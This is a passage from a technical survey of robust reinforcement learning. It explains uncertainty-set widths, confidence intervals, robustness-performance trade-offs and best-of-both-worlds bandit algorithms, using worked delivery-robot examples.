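The middle column makes this hard to accept as a general lesson. The planners' assumption was correct there, so the best expected-return policy should have done at least as well as any other. The planners maximised discounted return instead of the success rate, but with a discount factor of 0.99, this difference seems unlikely to explain the gap between 10% and 35%. The ordinary planner probably didn't find the best policy in the simulations it was allowed. Dam and colleagues suggest that planning for the worst case encourages more reliable decisions even when the model is right.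 If so, the worst-case calculation made up for a weak search, and a better search might reduce or remove the benefit.

Their third test, on when to exercise a financial option, looks more like a typical trade-off. The ordinary planner, which assumed that the price would rise with probability 0.5 at each step, earned a reward of about 5 under favourable conditions but almost 0 when the true probability was 0.8. The worst-case planners' rewards hardly changed. Dam and colleagues describe these rewards as conservative but stable, and argue that an investor may prefer them to higher but unreliable ones.

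### Savings that appear all at once

Some tests score policies only in the worst case, so they cannot show how much reward caution gives up in a benign environment. Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, compared a worst-case planner with an ordinary one on three models of three to six states, including one with a choice between a safe and a risky action. The ordinary planner's policies had a lower worst-case reward in all three. A designer would also need to know how much reward the worst-case policies gave up under the nominal model.

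An example in the same paper suggests that even a gradual series of tests can miss the danger. A stranded robot earns nothing until someone rescues it, then 1 point per step forever. Its long-run average reward is 1 if the chance of rescue at each step is positive, however small, and 0 if the chance is zero. The robot can instead stay near its base for a guaranteed 0.9 points per step. By this measure, a policy that risks getting stranded is better at rescue chances of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Caution saves something only when the chance is exactly zero, and then it can save the whole 0.9.

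## How wide should the set of possible environments be?

In the stranded-robot example, a worst-case learner takes the risk if its uncertainty set stops just short of a zero chance of rescue, and stays near its base if the set includes zero. A designer has two reasons to widen a set beyond the nominal model, which are sampling error in the estimated odds and future change in those odds. More data reduce sampling error by an amount the designer can calculate, but past data alone cannot put a bound on how much the odds will change.

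### Sampling error

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, use it to set the bounds for an interval learner. If the learner has tried an action N times in a state, the interval extends on either side of each observed frequency by

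√( log(2/γ) / (2N) )

Here log is the natural logarithm, and γ is the error rate (not the discount factor), meaning the chance that the interval misses the true probability. At an error rate of 0.05, this half-width is about 0.136 for N = 100 and 0.014 for N = 10,000. Making the interval ten times narrower requires a hundred times as much data.

Hoeffding's formula holds whatever the true probability is, so its interval is wider than necessary for rare events. If the delivery robot has fallen 10 times in 100 trips over the ice, Hoeffding's interval runs from 0 to 23.6%, compared with about 4% to 16% from the textbook formula. If the robot keeps falling on 10% of trips, the worst-case learner needs nearly 1,500 trips to prefer the ice using Hoeffding's interval and about 275 using the textbook interval. However, the textbook formula is only approximate. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain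 MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) mentions the Clopper–Pearson interval as a suitable choice. It never exceeds its stated error rate, and here it runs from about 5% to 18%.

The learner's guarantee relies on every interval containing its true probability. In a model with 1,000 uncertain transitions, about 50 intervals with an error rate of 5% would miss. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore divide the overall error rate by the number of transitions, so an overall rate of 5% becomes 0.005% for each interval. The half-width then rises from 0.136 to 0.230 for N = 100, and from 0.014 to 0.023 for N = 10,000. Because the error rate is inside a logarithm, the intervals widen by only 70%, and nearly three times as much data would restore the original width. Suilen and colleagues instead print a formula that divides the half-width by the number of transitions, which would narrow the intervals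 and undermine the guarantee.

### Future change

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution. If the robot falls on 10% of 10,000 trips over the ice in January, the interval for the chance of a fall runs from 8.6% to 11.4%, but it applies only to January. Suppose the designer judges that this chance could drift by 3 percentage points in either direction by March. The set then runs from about 5.6% to 14.4%, and the worst-case learner takes the dry path, because the ice is better only when the chance of a fall is below about 13.6%. More trips in January could bring the upper end close to 13%, and the learner would then take the ice. If the designer allows for a drift of 4 points, the upper end stays above 14% however many trips the robot makes, so the learner still takes the dry path.

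Records from several winters would show how far the odds have moved, but each winter counts as only one sample, and the designer still has to assume that the next one will resemble the others. Knowing what causes the change may allow a firmer limit. The exact allowance matters little if σH₀, the radius times the bias span, is within the tolerated loss even at the widest plausible radius. A learner that updates its intervals during use can have a smaller allowance if it detects the change in time.

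### The frontier between nominal and worst-case performance

A designer who cannot justify any one width can still compare what different amounts of caution cost. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that a worst-case policy can be mediocre under every model, and that its merit depends on a set which designers often choose ad hoc. They proposed giving each policy two scores and maximising

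λ × (return under the nominal model) + (1 − λ) × (worst-case return)

for every λ from 0 to 1. The learner is a worst-case learner at λ = 0 and an expected-return learner at λ = 1. The policies in between form a frontier, on which neither score can rise unless the other falls.

Xu and Mannor can compute the whole frontier when only the rewards are uncertain and the uncertainty in each state is independent of the others. Rewards don't affect which states a policy visits, so both scores depend on the same visit frequencies. The problem becomes a linear program in which λ appears only in the objective. One policy stays best over a range of λ, then a neighbouring policy becomes best, and the algorithm follows these changes from one end of the frontier to the other. In theory the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but they report that the method works well in practice.

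In their example, a manager decides at each stage whether to replace an ageing machine or keep running it at an uncertain cost. The ends of the frontier are:

| | Nominal cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-return policy | 16.79 | 29.28 |
| Worst-case policy | 18.76 | 25.68 |

Switching from the first policy to the second raises the nominal cost by about 12% and lowers the worst-case cost by about 12%. The manager can see these changes, and those for the policies in between, before choosing.

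Uncertain transitions are harder because the nominal model and the worst-case model lead the same policy to different states. Xu and Mannor show the difficulty with a small example. A process goes to a left or a right junction with equal probability. The right junction always leads to a final choice between a safe action, worth 5, and a risky action, worth 8 under the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. The left junction leads to a reward of 10 under the nominal model, but to the same final choice in the worst case. With λ at 1/2, the policies score as follows:

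| Action at the final choice | Nominal return | Worst-case return | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| Always risky | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Safe after the left junction, risky after the right | 9 | 4.5 | 6.75 |

After the left junction, the process reaches the final choice only in the worst case, where the safe action is better. After the right junction, it also reaches that choice under the nominal model, where the risky action gains 3 points, compared with the 1 point it loses in the worst case. The best action in the same state therefore depends on how the process got there. A step-by-step calculation based only on the present state can't find this policy, and the number of possible histories soon grows too large for a learner to consider them all.

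### Choosing the radius from a frontier

A simpler approach is to solve the ordinary worst-case problem at several radii and compare the resulting policies. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that designers should choose the radius this way rather than from a confidence level. A level such as 95% does not depend on the data or the costs, so there is no reason to expect it to give good results.

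They show that for a small radius, the worst-case expected cost is roughly the nominal expected cost plus a penalty. The penalty is the decision's sensitivity to errors in the model, multiplied by a weight σ that grows with the radius. For a total variation set, the sensitivity is the gap between the highest and lowest possible costs. Suppose plan A costs 10 on average but can cost from 5 to 25, while plan B costs 11 on average and can cost from 10 to 14. Their worst-case expected costs are then about 10 + 20σ and 11 + 4σ, so the learner switches to plan B when σ is above about 0.06. The designer may not know whether the right radius is 0.05 or 0.07, but can judge whether a range 16 points narrower is worth an extra point of average cost.

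If no point on the frontier seems to offer an acceptable trade-off, Gotoh and colleagues recommend changing the system itself. In their inventory example, contracts for returning stock reduce the sensitivity directly. But their analysis covers only single decisions. Their measure also describes only small errors in the model, so a policy with low sensitivity may still do badly after a large shift.

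A frontier does not always make one radius the clear choice. *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026), a logistics study, found no measurable gain in robustness at radii up to 0.2. Raising the radius from 0 to 0.4 improved the worst-case score from 0.261 to 0.271 and reduced plan quality by 2.1%. A radius of 0.8 improved the score to 0.309 and reduced quality by 10.7%. By these figures, a radius of 0.4 captures about a fifth of the gain at 0.8 for about a fifth of the loss in quality, although the study describes it as capturing most of the gain. Because the trade-off is so similar at both radii, the choice depends on how much the planner values the worst case.

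Some caution also lowers reward without adding any protection. Grand-Clément gives an example with two models in which the policies that are optimal in the worst case all earn 1 under the first model, but earn anything from 1 to 2 under the second. The worst-case objective scores all these policies equally, so it doesn't favor the one that earns 2. If the second model is the nominal one, a designer can avoid this loss by using nominal return to break ties.

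### The percentile criterion

A designer who wants to state a confidence level can apply it to the return instead of to the model. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, study this approach. The learner starts with a probability distribution over models, given the data, and solves:

choose π and y to make y as large as possible, subject to: R(π, P) is at least y with probability 1 − δ

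At δ = 0 this is the worst-case objective, and at δ = 0.5 the learner maximises the median return.

Suppose that after 10 falls in 100 trips, the designer's beliefs about the chance of a fall on the ice follow a bell curve with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 3 points. The chance is then below 14.9% with 95% probability, so the ice earns at least 7.0 with 95% confidence. The interval from 4% to 16% guaranteed only 6.8 because it also excluded chances below 4%, which would do no harm. If the designer requires less than about 88% confidence, the robot chooses the ice over the dry path.

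The difference is much larger when a policy depends on many uncertain transitions. Suppose a longer route crosses 25 icy stretches, each with the same record of 10 falls in 100 trips. The robot loses one point each time it falls, then carries on. The expected loss under the nominal model is 2.5 points.

- If every chance is at the top of its 95% interval, the expected loss is 4 points.
- If the designer widens the intervals so that all 25 hold at once with 95% confidence, the loss rises to about 4.8 points.
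- Under the percentile criterion, the expected loss is below about 2.75 points with 95% confidence.

Independent errors in the 25 estimates largely cancel, since the robot is unlikely to have been lucky on every stretch. A worst-case learner would get the same 2.75 points if its set let each chance rise to only 11%. That set would almost certainly exclude the true model, but the worst-case return calculated from it would still hold with 95% confidence. If one misjudged temperature affected all the stretches equally, the errors would not cancel, and the figure would be about 3.7 points.

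Finding the best policy by this criterion is NP-hard, so Behzadian and colleagues approximate it with a worst-case learner. They still require the set to contain the true model with probability 1 − δ, but they choose the set's shape. Their bound on the return lost through the approximation depends on how much the expected value of the next state can vary within the set, so the set can be wide in directions that don't affect the return.

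In one example from Behzadian and colleagues, an action leads to one of two states worth 0.25 each, or occasionally to a third worth −1. The learner is unsure how the good outcomes divide between the first two states and how often the bad one occurs. A standard set allows for error in both, although the split between the first two states doesn't affect the return. Behzadian and colleagues limit the probability of the bad state more tightly and the other probabilities more loosely. They report significantly better guarantees from sets of this kind than from earlier methods.

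The criterion requires the designer to supply a probability distribution over models, which a worst-case learner is supposed to do without. At 95% confidence, it also ignores how bad the return is under the remaining 5% of models. It accounts for future change only if the designer's distribution does.

### Misfortunes that could not occur together

Rectangular sets add further caution because they let errors in different estimates vary independently, as with the path whose two stretches were dangerous in opposite weather. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, give a medical example. A patient's genes and physiology affect every transition between states of health, so an error in one estimate should come with related errors in the others.

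Schnitzer and colleagues narrow the set with formulas that connect the transition probabilities. In their example, a Mars rover receives commands over two satellite channels of unknown reliability, θ₁ and θ₂. The chance that a command gets through is a known mixture of θ₁ and θ₂ that depends on the rover's position. Suppose the data put θ₁ between 0.8 and 0.9 at one position, and the average of θ₁ and θ₂ between 0.7 and 0.8 at another. Then θ₂ must be between 0.5 and 0.8. The learner can use this range at a third position that relies only on the second channel, even if it has never visited that position. An ordinary interval learner would have to allow any probability from 0 to 1 there.

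Solving the problem while keeping all these connections is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues' most practical method uses the connections only to tighten the interval for each transition, then runs ordinary robust value iteration. They compared it with a method that uses separate intervals, with the same 100,000 simulated runs and an overall confidence of 99.9% for both. The table gives each method's bounds on the value of the truly optimal policy.

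| Task | Separate intervals | Intervals tightened by shared parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, smallest version | 38.4 to 49.3 | 39.8 to 45 |
| Aircraft, smallest version | 0.67 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
| Mars rover, smallest version | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Betting game, largest version | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |

For the rover, the separate intervals could not guarantee any chance of success, while the tightened intervals guaranteed at least a 48.8% chance. Using the tightened intervals increased the calculation time from 92 to 115 seconds. A method that kept more of the connections timed out after two hours on the same task.

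All of this depends on the formulas being right. If no parameter values fit all the intervals, the set is empty, and Schnitzer and colleagues treat this as evidence against the formulas and return to the separate intervals. But a wrong formula may happen to fit the data, and then the learner gets a narrow set that excludes the true environment. Shared parameters also don't solve the problem of future change, since the method assumes that the parameters stay fixed. However, the designer has fewer allowances to choose, one for each parameter instead of one for each transition.

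Goyal and Grand-Clément model each transition distribution as a mixture of a few factors, which are themselves distributions over next states. Nature can change the factors but not their weights in each mixture. Suppose a "frail" factor has a weight of 20% in a mild state of health and 60% in a severe one. If Nature makes that factor worse, the patient's prospects worsen in both states, but three times as much in the severe one. If Nature chooses each factor independently, a form of value iteration still finds the best policy. In two test problems, the resulting policies had better nominal and worst-case returns than policies computed from sets that were rectangular by state.

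Another remedy is to give Nature a single budget for all its deviations. On the route with 25 icy stretches, suppose the squared deviations, in percentage points, can sum to at most about 24. Nature could then raise the chance on one stretch by 4.9 points or on all 25 by about 1 point each. The worst expected loss is about 2.75 points, the same as under the percentile criterion. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies sets of this kind and argues that the known proof of hardness does not apply to them, because that proof needs a very wide set with many separate constraints.

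### Robustness as a constraint

Training for robustness often adds a penalty to the learner's objective, and designers usually find the weight of the penalty by trial and error. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, propose stating a tolerance instead. Their learner maximises its normal return subject to

normal return − return under attack ≤ η × (size of normal return)

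where η is the tolerance. During training, the weight of the penalty rises while the policy breaks this limit and falls while it meets it.

The tolerance is relative to the policy's own return without an attack, so it doesn't limit how much normal return the designer gives up for safety. A policy that earns 100 points with or without an attack satisfies any tolerance, even if an expected-return policy would earn 1,000. The attacks also change only what the policy observes, such as the reading from a joint sensor, and not the transition probabilities. Even after setting η, the designer still has to choose the radius, which is how far an attack can shift each reading.

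Andam and colleagues tested two versions of the method, which estimate the damage from attacks differently, on three simulated robots. These are the average returns under one kind of attack:

| Robot | Version | η = 10% | η = 20% | η = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | RaC-SA | 4,476 | 4,435 | 4,802 |
| HalfCheetah | RaC-Radial | 888 | 4,680 | 3,769 |
| Hopper | RaC-SA | 1,057 | 1,226 | 610 |
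| Hopper | RaC-Radial | 1,396 | 1,526 | 1,151 |
| Walker2d | RaC-SA | 4,858 | 4,564 | 1,679 |
| Walker2d | RaC-Radial | 4,849 | 4,783 | 3,599 |

A tolerance of 20% gave the most consistent results. Tightening it to 10% made little difference on Walker2d but made one version perform very badly on HalfCheetah, where the other version did best at 50%. The standard deviation of returns between test runs was above 1,000 in several cases, so the smaller differences mean little.

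Andam and colleagues also report returns for one policy per robot and version, with no attack and under three kinds of attack. Under the most damaging attack, five of these six policies lost a larger share of their return than their tolerance allowed. For example, the RaC-Radial policy for Hopper had a tolerance of 20%, but its return fell 43%, from 2,617 to 1,487. This comparison is rough because the constraint applies to discounted return, while the reported figures are totals per run. But the method does allow violations, because it estimates some quantities from samples and leaves out part of the bound that would enforce the limit.

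## Can a learner find out how predictable the environment is and adapt?

A designer can fix the amount of caution in advance or build a learner that infers from its own experience whether the odds are stable. Yang and colleagues' second algorithm also uses data to choose between two kinds of policy, but it does so in a simulator before use. Other learners adapt while they act, and theorists have studied these most thoroughly on bandits in which the learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulls.

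### UCB1 and Exp3

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. In a stochastic bandit, each arm's rewards are drawn from a fixed probability distribution. In an adversarial bandit, an opponent sets the rewards, knowing the learner's algorithm but not the results of its random draws. Regret here is the total reward of the best single arm minus the learner's total.

UCB1, a standard algorithm for fixed odds, pulls the arm with the highest value of

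average reward so far + √( 2 log t / number of pulls so far )

where t is the number of the round. The second term is a bonus for arms the learner knows little about. After 1,000 rounds, an arm with an average of 0.6 over 900 pulls scores 0.72, and an arm with an average of 0.4 over 100 pulls scores 0.77, so UCB1 tries the second arm again. It stops returning to the worse arm once the bonus is smaller than the gap between the two averages. With a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, this takes roughly 700 pulls at a cost of 0.2 each. In general, regret grows with log T divided by the gap, where T is the number of rounds.

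Exp3, which is designed for rewards set by an opponent, keeps a running total for each arm and picks arms at random, favouring those with higher totals. Only the pulled arm's reward is revealed each round, so Exp3 divides that reward by the probability of pulling the arm before adding it to the total. A reward of 1 from an arm pulled a tenth of the time counts as 10, so each total is correct on average. The original version reserves a small share of pulls for arms chosen uniformly at random. Over T rounds, Exp3's regret is at most of order √T, whatever the opponent does.

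UCB1 can fail against an opponent because it makes no random choices. Suppose that arm 1 gives 1 point only in even rounds and arm 2 gives 1 point only in odd rounds. UCB1 tries arm 1, then arm 2, and gets nothing from either. If it breaks ties in favour of arm 1, it then alternates forever, choosing each arm only in rounds when that arm gives nothing. After a million rounds it has no points, while choosing either arm every time would have earned 500,000.

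These are the orders of magnitude for a million rounds, ignoring constants:

| | Fixed odds | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | log T, about 14 | up to order T, 1,000,000 |
| Exp3 | √T, or 1,000 | √T, or 1,000 |

UCB1's advantage disappears when the arms are almost equally good. If the gap between them is only 0.01, the rough calculation above gives UCB1 a regret of nearly 2,800.

Exp3 is cautious in Savage's sense, since it limits the largest regret. Wald's maximin rule cannot distinguish between policies here, because an opponent who can set every reward to 0 reduces every policy's guaranteed return to 0. The reward Exp3 loses per round through caution also shrinks over time. A regret of 1,000 over a million rounds is 0.001 per round, whereas the cautious learner in the trap bandit kept losing 0.4 per pull.

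### Obtaining both rates

Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, asked whether one algorithm could have both low rates without being told which kind of bandit it faces. Their algorithm, SAO, starts by assuming fixed odds and keeps checking that assumption. With two arms, it works as follows:

1. Pull the arms at random, with equal probability, until one is clearly ahead.
2. Then pull mostly the leader, but return to the other arm with probability τ/(2t), where τ is the length of the first phase.
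3. After each of these later rounds, check that the rewards are consistent with fixed odds. If they are not, switch permanently to a version of Exp3.

If the first phase lasts 10,000 of a million rounds, the chance of retesting the other arm falls from 50% to 0.5%, and the learner retests it about 23,000 times in all.

One check is whether the leader's estimated lead stays within a band. A shrinking lead suggests that the neglected arm has improved, while a lead that is too large should have ended the first phase sooner. The other check compares two estimates of each arm's average, a plain one and one that corrects for the probability of each pull, as Exp3 does. Under fixed odds, the two should nearly agree. The checks must be strict enough that an opponent who passes them can do little damage, but loose enough that arms with fixed odds rarely fail them, and Bubeck and Slivkins prove that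 they can be both. SAO's regret grows as √T against an opponent and as log T under fixed odds, up to extra logarithmic factors.

Those factors make SAO impractical. The proof requires a lead of 24C/√t before the first phase can end, where C is of order log T. If C equals log T, a run of a million rounds needs about 110,000 rounds of exploration, even when one arm always gives a reward and the other never does. Bubeck and Slivkins call SAO a theoretical proof of concept.

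Later algorithms have no switch. They use a method called follow the regularised leader, which chooses the pull probabilities that minimise the estimated past loss plus a penalty for concentrating too much on one arm. Jin and Luo (2020), in *Simultaneously Learning Stochastic and Adversarial Episodic MDPs with Known Transition*, review why this works. With two arms and a suitable penalty, expected regret satisfies

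regret ≤ B × the sum over rounds of √(qₜ / t)

where B is a constant and qₜ is the probability of pulling the worse arm in round t. Since qₜ is at most 1, the sum is at most about 2√T, which is the protection against an opponent.

Under fixed odds with a gap of Δ, each pull of the worse arm costs Δ, so the expected regret is also the sum of Δqₜ. Every term in the bound satisfies

B√(qₜ / t) ≤ ½Δqₜ + B²/(2Δt)

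The first parts on the right add up to half the regret. Moving that half to the left shows that the regret is at most B²/Δ times (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T), which grows like log T. The learner therefore has the lower regret without deciding which kind of bandit it faces.

The same argument covers cases in between. Suppose the rewards start with fixed odds, and an opponent then alters them by a total amount C. Regret is then of order log T + √(C log T), and the √T limit still holds. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and the gap, this gives:

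| Total corruption C | Order of regret |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 |
| 100 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 386 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

An opponent who turns 10,000 wins into losses over a million rounds has altered 1% of them. The added regret grows with the square root of the corruption, so a hundred times as much corruption adds only about ten times as much regret.

### From bandits to decision processes

Jin and Luo apply the same method to decision processes with fixed-length episodes that all begin in the same state. The learner sees losses only for the states and actions it visits. It chooses how often to visit each state-action pair, rather than choosing actions directly. An episode's expected loss is then the sum of each pair's loss times the probability of visiting it, so the problem resembles a bandit with extra constraints. Theirs was the first learner for decision processes with regret of order log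 T under fixed odds, √T against an opponent, and roughly √C in between. But it had to know the transition probabilities.

Jin, Huang and Luo (2021), in *The best of both worlds*, removed that requirement. Errors in the estimated transitions could have added too much regret, but they prove that under fixed odds these errors add at most a fraction of the regret itself plus some logarithmic terms. They then subtract that fraction, as in the bandit proof. Regret under fixed odds therefore grows as log² T, which is about 190 for a million episodes.

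Both methods search over the whole decision process at once. *Best of Both Worlds Policy Optimization* (Dann, Wei and Zimmert, 2023) obtains similar rates with less computation by running what amounts to a separate bandit algorithm in each state. *A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond* (Dann, Wei and Zimmert, 2023) gives a way to convert many existing worst-case algorithms into ones that adapt. The procedure picks one action as the likely best, and a higher-level learner chooses between that candidate and a worst-case algorithm that handles the other actions. If the learner takes one of the other actions more than half the time over a long enough period, that action becomes the new candidate.

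Work in 2025 and 2026 has refined the guarantees and extended them to new settings. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (2025) considers learners that observe only the total loss of each episode. *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (2026) studies bounds that depend on features of the data, such as the best policy's total loss, L*. If the best policy loses 10,000 points over T = 1,000,000 episodes, √L* is 100, while √T is 1,000. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) seeks such bounds for learners that must estimate the transitions.

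*Narrowing the Gap between Adversarial and Stochastic MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Tiapkin, Chzhen and Stoltz, 2025) improves the regret bound for a learner that assumes an opponent, when there are many states. The learner doesn't adapt to how predictable the environment is. It sees the whole reward function after each episode. As the number of states increases, its regret grows no faster than the best possible rate under fixed odds. The previous bound had an extra factor of the square root of the number of states, but depended less on the length of an episode. With ten steps per episode, the new bound is lower above about 1,000 states.

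A learner cannot always adapt without some loss of performance. *Best of both worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that experiment for a while and then must identify the best arm. Against an opponent, pulling arms uniformly at random gives the optimal error rate. A learner that keeps this protection against an opponent can match the best error rate on only some of the problems with fixed odds. A designer who trains a policy and freezes it before use faces a similar problem, because only the final choice counts.

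### Gaps in the guarantees

In nearly all of these results, the opponent controls the losses but not the transitions. Dann, Wei and Zimmert state in their policy optimisation paper that the transitions stay fixed in both regimes. The delivery robot's chance of falling on the ice is a transition probability, so this kind of guarantee would cover a change in the price of a delivery but not a change in the chance of a fall when the ice thaws.

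*Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes low-regret learning as impossible in general when an opponent fully controls the transitions. Small problems are an exception. The delivery robot has only two routes, so it can treat each as an arm. A thaw then changes only one arm's rewards, which Exp3 could handle. In principle, a learner can treat every policy as an arm in any finite task, but 20 states with four actions each give more than a trillion arms. By Exp3's usual bound, the learner would need about 3,000 trillion episodes to bring its average regret below a tenth of the range of rewards.

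*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) studies learning when transitions are hostile at a few fixed steps of each episode. In a task with 20 states and four actions, each additional hostile step multiplies the paper's general regret bound by 40, so the learner needs 1,600 times as many episodes to guarantee the same average regret. If the hostile steps are consecutive, each additional one multiplies the bound by about 9 and the number of episodes by about 80. Learning may therefore be manageable when one or two steps are hostile, but not when every step is.

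A learner can also tolerate an opponent that corrupts the transitions only slightly. But the better of the regret bounds that Jin and colleagues cite for this case grows in proportion to the total corruption C, rather than √C. When C is 10,000, that bound is at least 10,000, compared with about 400 when the opponent can corrupt only the losses.

Low regret is also a modest standard, because regret compares the learner with only one fixed policy. In the alternating bandit, Exp3 has low regret if it finishes with about 500,000 points, but a learner that detected the pattern would earn 1,000,000. Similarly, if a robot's best route changes with the seasons, the robot can have almost no regret and still earn far less than one that switches routes when the seasons change.

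Regret is also calculated from the rewards the opponent actually set, although the opponent might have set different ones if the learner had behaved differently. A car that always drives aggressively may have low regret against the traffic it has provoked. Guarantees can weaken further when opponents react strongly to the learner. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) shows that the regret bound for its algorithm, COMPASS-Hedge, can then rise from √T to a higher power of T, where T is the number of rounds. If that power were 0.75, a bound of 1,000 over a million rounds would become about 32,000.

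The logarithmic rates apply to regret measured against the arm with the highest expected reward, not the arm that ends up with the highest total. If two arms each give 1 point on the toss of a fair coin, the first kind of regret is zero whatever the learner chooses, but after a million rounds the luckier arm's score is about 280 points above the average. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) notes that a limit on the first kind of regret doesn't limit the second.

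Most of the proofs also require bounded losses, and the regret bound scales with their range. In the trap bandit, rewards ran from −1000 to 1, so a bound of √T times the range is about 10,000 points over 100 pulls. That is too loose to be useful for such a short run, because a learner that pulled the trapped arm every time would have an expected regret of only 960.

### Intervals that narrow and widen

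A worst-case learner can adapt in a different way, by revising its uncertainty set. In robust anytime learning, Suilen and colleagues do this with linearly updating intervals. Each bound on a probability changes by the rule

new bound = (n × old bound + k) / (n + N)

where k is the number of times the outcome occurred in N new tries, and n is the number of past tries that the old bound counts for. The learner keeps a small and a large value of n. It uses the large one if the observed frequency is on the expected side of the bound, and the small one if the frequency is beyond the bound.

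Suppose the interval for the probability of falling on the ice is 8% to 12%, and the two values of n are 20 and 100. The robot then makes another 100 trips.

| Falls in 100 new trips | New interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% to 11% | 2 points |
| 40 | 24% to 35% | 11 points |

In the second row, the upper bound rises quickly because its old data count as only 20 trips. The lower bound rises more slowly, so the interval widens. It still excludes 40%, because each new bound is an average of the old bound and the observed frequency. The worst-case learner has reacted to the change, but its guarantee remains too optimistic until more data arrive.

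This example tests each bound separately, as in one of Suilen and colleagues' lemmas. Their printed formula instead applies a single test to all of an action's outcomes. With only two outcomes, as here, that single test makes both bounds use the small n after a conflict, and the interval moves but never widens.

Both values of n normally grow with every new try, so after thousands of trips the old data outweigh any new try and the interval barely moves. For environments that may change, Suilen and colleagues cap both values. A lower cap makes the learner react faster, but its intervals converge more slowly and are more affected by chance variation.

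The paper compares the method with three others on six small tasks, repeating each experiment 100 times. One used point estimates, so it was an expected-return learner. Another used Hoeffding intervals. The third was a version of UCRL2 modified to produce worst-case policies. UCRL2 normally acts on the most favourable model in its uncertainty set.

On every task, the linearly updating learner was the first to find an optimal policy, although the Hoeffding learner did about equally well on some. UCRL2 was the slowest. On one task, misleading early data led all three interval learners to choose badly. The linearly updating and Hoeffding learners needed about 100 trajectories, or practice runs, to recover, while UCRL2 needed more than 100,000.

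In a betting game with a 20% chance of winning each bet, only the point-estimate learner performed below the optimum, and it took almost 10,000 trajectories to recover. The interval learners had an easier task because their cautious starting policy was already the best one. The point-estimate learner tended to overestimate how well its policies would perform, while the interval learners' predictions were generally conservative.

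Suilen and colleagues also ran a test in which the environment changed. The learner has to get through a chain of 30 states. One action moves it forward with probability 95% and otherwise sends it back to the start, and a second action has these probabilities reversed. They swapped the two actions' probabilities after 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 trajectories. Reaching the end takes about 69 steps on average if the learner repeats the good action and more than 10³⁷ if it repeats the bad one, so a learner that doesn't notice the swap is effectively stuck.

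Suilen and colleagues capped the influence of old data for the linearly updating learner, the point-estimate learner and UCRL2. They left out Hoeffding intervals, whose guarantee requires fixed probabilities. Only the linearly updating learner found the best policy both before and after the swap, and it adapted faster with lower caps. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single abrupt change in a simple task, and none of the other learners was designed to detect changes.

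The learner also has to keep trying actions that look bad. If the delivery robot stops crossing the ice after a run of falls, it gets no more data about the ice, so it can't discover that conditions have improved. Suilen and colleagues' learner therefore explores with an optimistic policy, which assumes the best case in each interval, and mixes in random actions. It computes the cautious, worst-case policy separately for later use, so it isn't cautious while it learns.

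### Traps

Exploring this way is acceptable only if the learner can recover from its mistakes. In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) attribute the difficulty of learning by acting to traps, which are actions whose damage the learner can never undo.

For example, suppose a robot has to cross one of two bridges. One leads to a reward of 1 point per step forever, and the other collapses. If the robot can't tell which is which, every policy has at least a 50% chance of disaster in one of the two possible worlds. In a bandit problem, a wrong pull wastes one round but gives the learner information for the next, whereas the robot finds out which bridge is safe only after it can no longer use that information.

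Ryabko and Hutter call an environment recoverable if the best long-run average reward is still achievable after any finite sequence of actions. They call it value-stable if recovery is also quick, meaning that the total reward permanently lost after k bad steps grows more slowly than k. They prove that for any countable list of value-stable environments, a single policy eventually achieves the best long-run average reward in whichever of them the learner faces. Every Markov decision process with finitely many states is value-stable if some policy keeps returning to every state. The theorem doesn't bound how long the learning takes.

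Another of their examples shows why slow recovery is not enough. One action always gives 1 point. The other gives 2, but only once the learner has taken the first action at least s times and has repeated the second more times in a row than it has ever taken the first. The learner doesn't know s, and in one possible world the second action never gives any points. After taking the first action 1,000 times, the learner needs 1,001 steps without reward to test the second, and a failed test doesn't rule out a larger s. If it keeps testing, its average reward per step repeatedly falls to half a point or less in the world where the second action is worthless. If it stops, it misses the 2 points in some other world.

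For environments with traps, Ryabko and Hutter offer only a weaker guarantee, that a learner can eventually achieve the average reward still available after the worst possible sequence of actions. If some action can destroy the robot, that reward is zero, so even a policy that destroys the robot on its first trip meets the guarantee.

The results for episodic decision processes avoid this problem by assuming that every episode starts again from the same state. That assumption holds for a robot that an operator can return to the depot, but not for one that falls into a river. Suilen and colleagues also let their learner restart, and they assume it knows from the beginning which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. This knowledge helps against traps because the designer can rule out an action before the robot tries it.

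## What happens to performance and safety in robots?

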